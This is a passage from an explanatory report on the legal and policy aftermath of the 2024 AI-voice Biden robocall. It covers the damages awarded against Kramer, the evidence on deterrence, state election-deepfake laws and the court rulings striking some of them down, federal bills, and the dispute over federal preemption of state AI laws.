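The FCC's findings helped increase the damages in the voters' suit against Kramer. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the TCPA and another $2,000 under the two state election laws. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire could triple the total if Kramer had acted knowingly or wilfully, and the magistrate judge called the FCC's findings in the $6 million case "persuasive evidence" that he had. Tripling brought the award to $7,500 per voter. The findings behind a fine can therefore help private plaintiffs even if the fine goes uncollected.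 If each of the 9,581 calls had led to a successful TCPA claim at the tripled rate of $1,500, Kramer would have owed more than $14 million, but only three recipients joined the suit.

The nationwide injunction bars Kramer, among other things, from using an autodialer for election calls in which an altered recording makes someone appear to say something they did not, unless that person has agreed. This comes closer to banning deepfake calls than the FCC's ruling, because it requires permission from the person being imitated rather than the person being called. Kramer risks being held in contempt of court if he disobeys, but the order binds only him and anyone working with him.

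The judgment is a weaker precedent than Caren Short of the League of Women Voters suggested when she called it "a critical precedent against the weaponization of artificial intelligence in elections". Nobody argued the other side, and the magistrate judge assumed without deciding that private groups may sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that forbids intimidating voters, which courts disagree about. The Justice Department supported the League's right to sue in July 2024, as ABC News' *Justice Department defends group's right to sue over AI robocalls* reported, but its view does not settle the question.

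Kramer dismissed the suit as a publicity stunt. "I never responded to them because I was already acquitted on 22 counts," he told a reporter, in a story carried by Insurance Journal. He said he would not pay the $22,500 either. Refusing is riskier than ignoring the FCC, because a court has already ruled and the voters can ask it to enforce the judgment. The voters' lawyers said they would explore further action if he did not pay.

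### What would count as deterrence

The best argument that the penalties worked is that Kramer was caught. The magician who made the recording says Kramer told him after the calls that nobody could trace them because the number was spoofed. Within ten days, the phone industry's tracing group had given the FCC information that led to Lingo. Kramer then spent a year facing prison and had to post $10,000 in bail. A consultant who hopes to keep getting hired would probably find that frightening, whatever the verdict. It would matter less to someone abroad, or to someone who wanted publicity, as Kramer says he did.

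Some evidence suggests that the law also restrains established groups. The Club for Growth would not have needed to file its petition, which AP covered in October 2026, if it had expected no consequences for ignoring the current rules. However, this shows respect for the consent requirement, not necessarily fear of a penalty like Kramer's.

No later AI-voice robocall in an American election has become as well known as the Biden one, but with only one famous case as a baseline, this is weak evidence that the penalties deterred anyone. If hoaxes on that scale happened at random, about once per election cycle on average, more than a third of cycles would have none. Smaller hoaxes may also have gone unnoticed. Sullivan learned of the Biden calls only because the message told people to call her number, and a few hundred calls imitating a local official might never make the news. Would-be imitators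 may also have decided that such calls don't work, since Biden won the primary easily, or that posting a fake online is simpler.

Campaigns have clearly not been deterred from using AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026, citing Poynter) reported that spending on such ads for the November midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is high because the 2024 figure was small, apparently only about $60,000, but $187 million is still a large total. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Fortune, 2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue that the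 candidate never gave.

The growth in these ads counts against the broader hope that punishing Kramer would make political operatives wary of deepfakes in general. It does not show that the penalties failed to deter fraudulent calls, because Kramer was fined for spoofing and Lingo for improper attestation, and neither offence can occur in an online video. None of the penalties over the Biden calls depended on the FCC's 2024 ruling, and it is unclear whether any later penalty has, so operatives have had little chance to learn what the penalty for violating it would be.

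Better evidence would have to come from people who considered making such calls and decided against it. Dialing companies could disclose how often they turn away clients who want to use cloned voices, and whether that changed after Lingo settled. The industry's tracing group could publish counts of AI-voiced political calls over several elections, which researchers could compare with the number of fakes on channels where no one faced a penalty. If fear of punishment was deterring callers, fake calls should have increased after the acquittal in June 2025, and again after the Supreme Court confirmed a year later that nobody has to pay an FCC fine until the government wins in court.

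## How the episode shaped state laws and the debate in Congress

Many states passed laws on AI in political messages before they could see whether the FCC's penalties would work. At least 18 had such laws by September 2024, when the FCC fined Kramer, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Elections* (Hooshidary and Kuckuk, 2024), a report for the National Conference of State Legislatures. Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* reported that the total rose from five before 2024 to 25 in May 2025. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* put it at 28 in January 2026, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* at 31 by July.

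All the lists show the same steep rise in state laws, but they differ in which laws they include. Massachusetts passed a law in November 2024 that expired the following February, but Public Citizen's *Tracker* still shows it as enacted, along with a Hawaii law that a court has struck down. The *Tracker* shows enacted bills in 33 states by June 2026, two more than MultiState's total, although MultiState also includes laws that courts have blocked. *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (Larkin, 2025) compares 18 states but leaves out Florida and Mississippi, which had both acted in April 2024. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* includes New Jersey because of a general criminal law on deepfakes, while Public Citizen records no enacted election law there.

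### Did the robocall cause the wave?

Larkin calls the Biden robocall "a catalyst" for many states, including New Hampshire, and the timing is consistent with that. According to Public Citizen's list, sixteen states without an election-deepfake law enacted one in 2024, all in March or later. After the calls, New Hampshire lawmakers argued that tracing a fake to its source was not enough and backed a bill requiring labels.

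But legislators in Wisconsin, Ohio, Illinois, New Jersey and New York had introduced deepfake bills in 2023, before the January robocall, and Wisconsin had a law by March 2024. Five other states enacted theirs that March, within ten weeks of the calls, which suggests that many of the bills had already been drafted. Ilana Beller of Public Citizen linked the 2024 surge to the coming presidential election. States kept passing laws in 2025 and 2026 without another hoax as famous as Kramer's. The robocall probably helped pass bills that were already under way, and mattered most in the state where it happened.

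The FCC's ruling seems to have influenced the states less than the calls did. The FCC had applied an existing law to AI robocalls, and New Hampshire's prosecutors also relied on existing law when they charged Kramer with voter suppression. Hooshidary and Kuckuk cited those charges as a sign that some states might not need AI laws, an argument that looks weaker since Kramer was acquitted. Most legislatures wrote new laws anyway, and they based them on labels and election dates instead of the recipient's consent.

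### New Hampshire's label and Minnesota's ban

New Hampshire's labelling law, passed in the summer of 2024, applies in the 90 days before an election. Anyone who distributes a deepfake of a candidate in that period must add a statement that AI generated or manipulated it and that it "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". A recording must include the statement, clearly spoken, at the beginning and the end, and at least every two minutes in between. Larkin notes that only the candidate or election official depicted in the deepfake may ask a court to stop it.

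To comply with the law, the Biden call would have had to begin by announcing that it was fake, which would have made it useless to Kramer. In that respect the law deals with deception more directly than the FCC's ruling does, though its remedy suits the case less well. Biden could perhaps have sought an injunction, but the voters who got the calls and Kathleen Sullivan, whose number Kramer used, could not. No court could have acted within the hour or so that the calls lasted. Kramer might also have argued that the law did not apply, since it refers to candidates who appear on the ballot and Biden was a write-in.

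Minnesota banned election deepfakes in 2023 and tightened the ban in 2024. The law makes it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election if the person depicted has not consented and the sharer intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result. The sharer must also know that it is a deepfake, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. A first offence can bring 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offence within five years can bring five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

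| | FCC's 2024 ruling | New Hampshire | Minnesota |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Media covered | Phone calls | Audio, images and video | Audio, images and video |
| Whose consent matters | The person called | Nobody's | The person depicted |
| Effect of a label | None | Makes the deepfake lawful | None |
| When it applies | Always | 90 days before an election | 90 days before an election |

MultiState lists Maryland, Oregon and Texas alongside Minnesota as states that prohibit deceptive political deepfakes even when labelled. Larkin put Oregon among the states that require labels, so sources disagree on which states ban these deepfakes and which require labels.

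### Why the courts treat these laws differently from the TCPA

Both kinds of state law depend on what a message shows. The TCPA's restriction on robocalls to cellphones mostly applies regardless of content, which has protected it in court. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political consultants who wanted to robocall cellphones asked the Supreme Court to strike down the restriction because Congress had favoured one kind of message by exempting calls that collected government debts. The justices struck down the exemption and left the restriction in force.

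A law that singles out speech for its content usually has to pass a test called strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and does so in the least restrictive way. Judges have readily accepted fair elections as a compelling interest, but the state laws have failed the second requirement.

California's AB 2839 was the first to lose in court. It let people sue over "materially deceptive" election content for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days afterwards. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label. Christopher Kohls, who makes parody videos, sued on the day the governor signed the law. Two weeks later, U.S. District Judge John Mendez blocked most of it, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", but left one provision about audio in place. In August 2025 he blocked the law permanently, ruling in *Kohls v Bonta* that it discriminated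 by content, viewpoint and speaker. The state has appealed.

Earlier that month, Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove some deepfakes of candidates after users reported them (Bloomberg Law, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). He ruled that Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post, overrode the law, and he did not decide whether it violated free speech.

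Hawaii's law looked milder because anyone could avoid it with a disclaimer, but it covered about nine months of every election year, and the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters as large as the largest text. Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down in January 2026 in a suit by the satirical site the Babylon Bee. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of her reasoning. She wrote that defamation and fraud usually require real harm, while this law punished people for recklessly creating a "risk" of harm to a candidate's prospects, and speakers and officials would each have to guess at that risk. She also thought Hawaii could have answered false claims, taught voters to spot fakes or enforced existing laws.

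The state's expert had argued that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to work. Park was not persuaded, but her answer is harder to apply to the Biden calls, which went out two days before the vote and reached people privately, so nobody could post a reply. Her point about existing laws is stronger. The Babylon Bee's side had noted that Hawaii already forbids knowingly false statements about the time, date, place or means of voting, and the state offered no evidence that the laws it had were inadequate. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire.

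In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters found that Montana's deepfake law probably violated the First Amendment. The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) requires a label on deepfakes of candidates or parties that political groups pay for within 60 days of the start of voting. A political committee called Accountability in State Government had mailed flyers with photos of candidates doctored to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's campaign regulator opened an investigation. He later said that he would dismiss the complaints, but Watters let the committee's lawsuit continue. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains that her order protects only the committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. It freed them to run the AI ads they had planned for the general election, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s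 AI campaign ad law* (2026), but every other group in the state still had to use labels.

Minnesota's law is harsher than any of these and has survived so far, mainly because no court has ruled on whether it is constitutional. The trial judge denied an injunction to Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, and in February 2026 a federal appeals court held only that the judge had not abused her discretion (MLex, *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal*, 2026). Elon Musk's company X also sued. The judge threw out its claim that Section 230 overrides the law because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, 2025). X amended its suit, and in the latest reported step, the state's attorney general asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution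 (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

A ban that nobody enforces is hard to challenge, but Montana's labeling rule went to court soon after officials tried to enforce it.

### Whether the laws are worth having

Larkin found no apparent prosecutions under any of these laws in the 2024 elections and called them "largely symbolic". That was fair at the time, though many of the laws were only months old and some campaigns may have quietly complied. The Montana complaints show that candidates have since begun to use them. Megan Bellamy of the Voting Rights Lab, which tracks election laws, doubted that small fines would deter those who could afford them. Wisconsin's fine is $1,000 per violation, and she thought a campaign might pay that for a deepfake that went viral.

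Other weaknesses come from how the laws are drafted. Burniston (2025), in *State and Regulatory Agency Approaches to Limiting Deepfakes in Political Advertising*, tested the laws against well-known fakes. Michigan's rule starts 90 days before an election, so it would have missed the DeSantis campaign's images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, which appeared much earlier. Several states, including New Hampshire, cover only deepfakes that injure a candidate. Such a law would not cover the AI image Trump shared in August 2024 of Taylor Swift appearing to endorse him, because the image was meant to help him.

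Legislators included these limits partly to satisfy the First Amendment, so closing the gaps would make the laws easier to attack in court. Burniston thought many of the laws could survive a challenge anyway. On this view, judges should treat a deepfake rule as a limit on the manner of speech, because a speaker can make the same point without a deepfake. A simple labelling requirement should be even easier to defend, since the Supreme Court lets states require advertisers to disclose purely factual information to prevent deception.

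The later rulings in Hawaii and Montana went against the first argument, because both judges treated the laws as restrictions on content. The second argument is still unresolved. Hawaii banned deceptive deepfakes but exempted labelled ones, a design Burniston calls "hybrid". Florida only requires political ads to disclose that AI helped make them, and none of these rulings tested a law like that. Mendez himself wrote in 2024 that a sufficiently narrow labelling rule "could pass constitutional muster". However, the precedent on factual disclosures concerned a lawyer's advertising, and courts protect political speech more strongly than commercial speech.

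The R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes even the labels. Its *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) argued that there was "little evidence" that AI had affected the 2024 campaign as much as people feared, and that enforcement makes officials the judges of political truth. R Street shared Carr's worry that voters would come to trust anything without a label. It also noted that no federal court had yet blocked a disclosure law, but the Hawaii ruling has since done so.

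Public Citizen responds that the worst case has not happened yet. It worries about a convincing fake that appears hours before the polls open, too late for anyone to debunk it. New Hampshire's secretary of state, David Scanlan, also wanted action, but told a Senate panel in 2024 that states could not handle the problem alone and that the country needed uniform rules backed by federal power.

R Street is probably right that 2024 offered little evidence of harm, and Public Citizen is right that one election is a poor guide to the next. The two sides come closest to agreeing on lies about how to vote. R Street criticised a Massachusetts bill but said it would have been better if it had covered only false information about the voting process. Kramer's message was of that kind. A law against such lies would leave satire of candidates alone and would not need to mention AI. But a prosecution under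 even a narrow law can fail, as Kramer's acquittal on voter suppression charges showed.

### What Congress considered

Senators introduced the main Senate bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, in September 2023, before the robocall. It would prohibit people from distributing materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates. Unlike the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation that the FEC enforces, the bill would apply to anyone, including the independent group with the fake Social Security clip, and would cover every medium. It would face the same objection that defeated California's law.

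The AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024 would instead require a disclaimer on political ads that contain AI-generated content. It would give the FEC a labelling rule like the one the FCC had proposed for broadcasters, but the FEC's rule could also cover online ads. The Senate Rules Committee approved both bills in May 2024, but neither got a floor vote.

The QUIET Act, a House bill introduced days after the New Hampshire calls, is the closest to the FCC's work. Under the 2024 ruling, a robocaller needs consent but does not have to tell the listener that the voice is artificial. The bill would require that disclosure and double the maximum penalties when a caller uses AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Higher penalties would change little for a caller like Kramer, who has not paid the fine he already owes. The disclosure requirement would matter more to callers who obey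 the law, especially if the FCC waived consent for political calls.

The Securing Elections From AI Deception Act, another House bill that Hooshidary and Kuckuk describe, fits the Biden calls better than any of these. It would prohibit using AI to deprive or defraud people of their right to vote.

All four bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Sponsors reintroduced the Protect Elections and QUIET acts that year. Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* still described an "absence of federal rules" on AI in elections, and there is no sign that Congress has passed any of the bills since. The reintroduced bills will also lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

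Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It would not have covered the Biden calls. Intimate images are easier to regulate because few people defend them as contributions to public debate. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) made the same comparison between state laws, saying that California had been regulating "really protected political speech". By Ballotpedia's count, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes in January 2026, compared with 28 for political ones.

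### The fight over preemption

While states were adding laws, some in Congress wanted to stop them. In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to a budget bill to bar states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Public Citizen called it "dangerous" and complained that Congress was threatening the states' work on deepfakes after failing to pass protections of its own. Forty state attorneys general also objected, and listed laws against deepfakes that mislead voters among those at risk. The House passed the provision, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it.

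In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could limit what states do about AI, whereas the FCC had presented its 2024 robocall ruling as a new tool for state attorneys general.

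The FCC would have a harder time justifying an override of state law than it had justifying the robocall ruling. An agency can override state law only where Congress has given it authority. The TCPA mentions artificial voices, but no comparable statute gives the FCC authority over AI models. Burniston points out that since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Carr, who would lead the proceeding as chairman, argued in 2024 that the FCC lacked the power to require AI labels on campaign ads. Even if the FCC could set a disclosure standard for companies that build AI models, that standard might not conflict with a state's labelling rule for campaigns.

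Federal law has already overridden one state election-deepfake law without FCC action, when Judge Mendez applied Section 230 to California's AB 2655. Satirists and a political committee, not the Justice Department, won the other rulings against state laws, which rested on the First Amendment.
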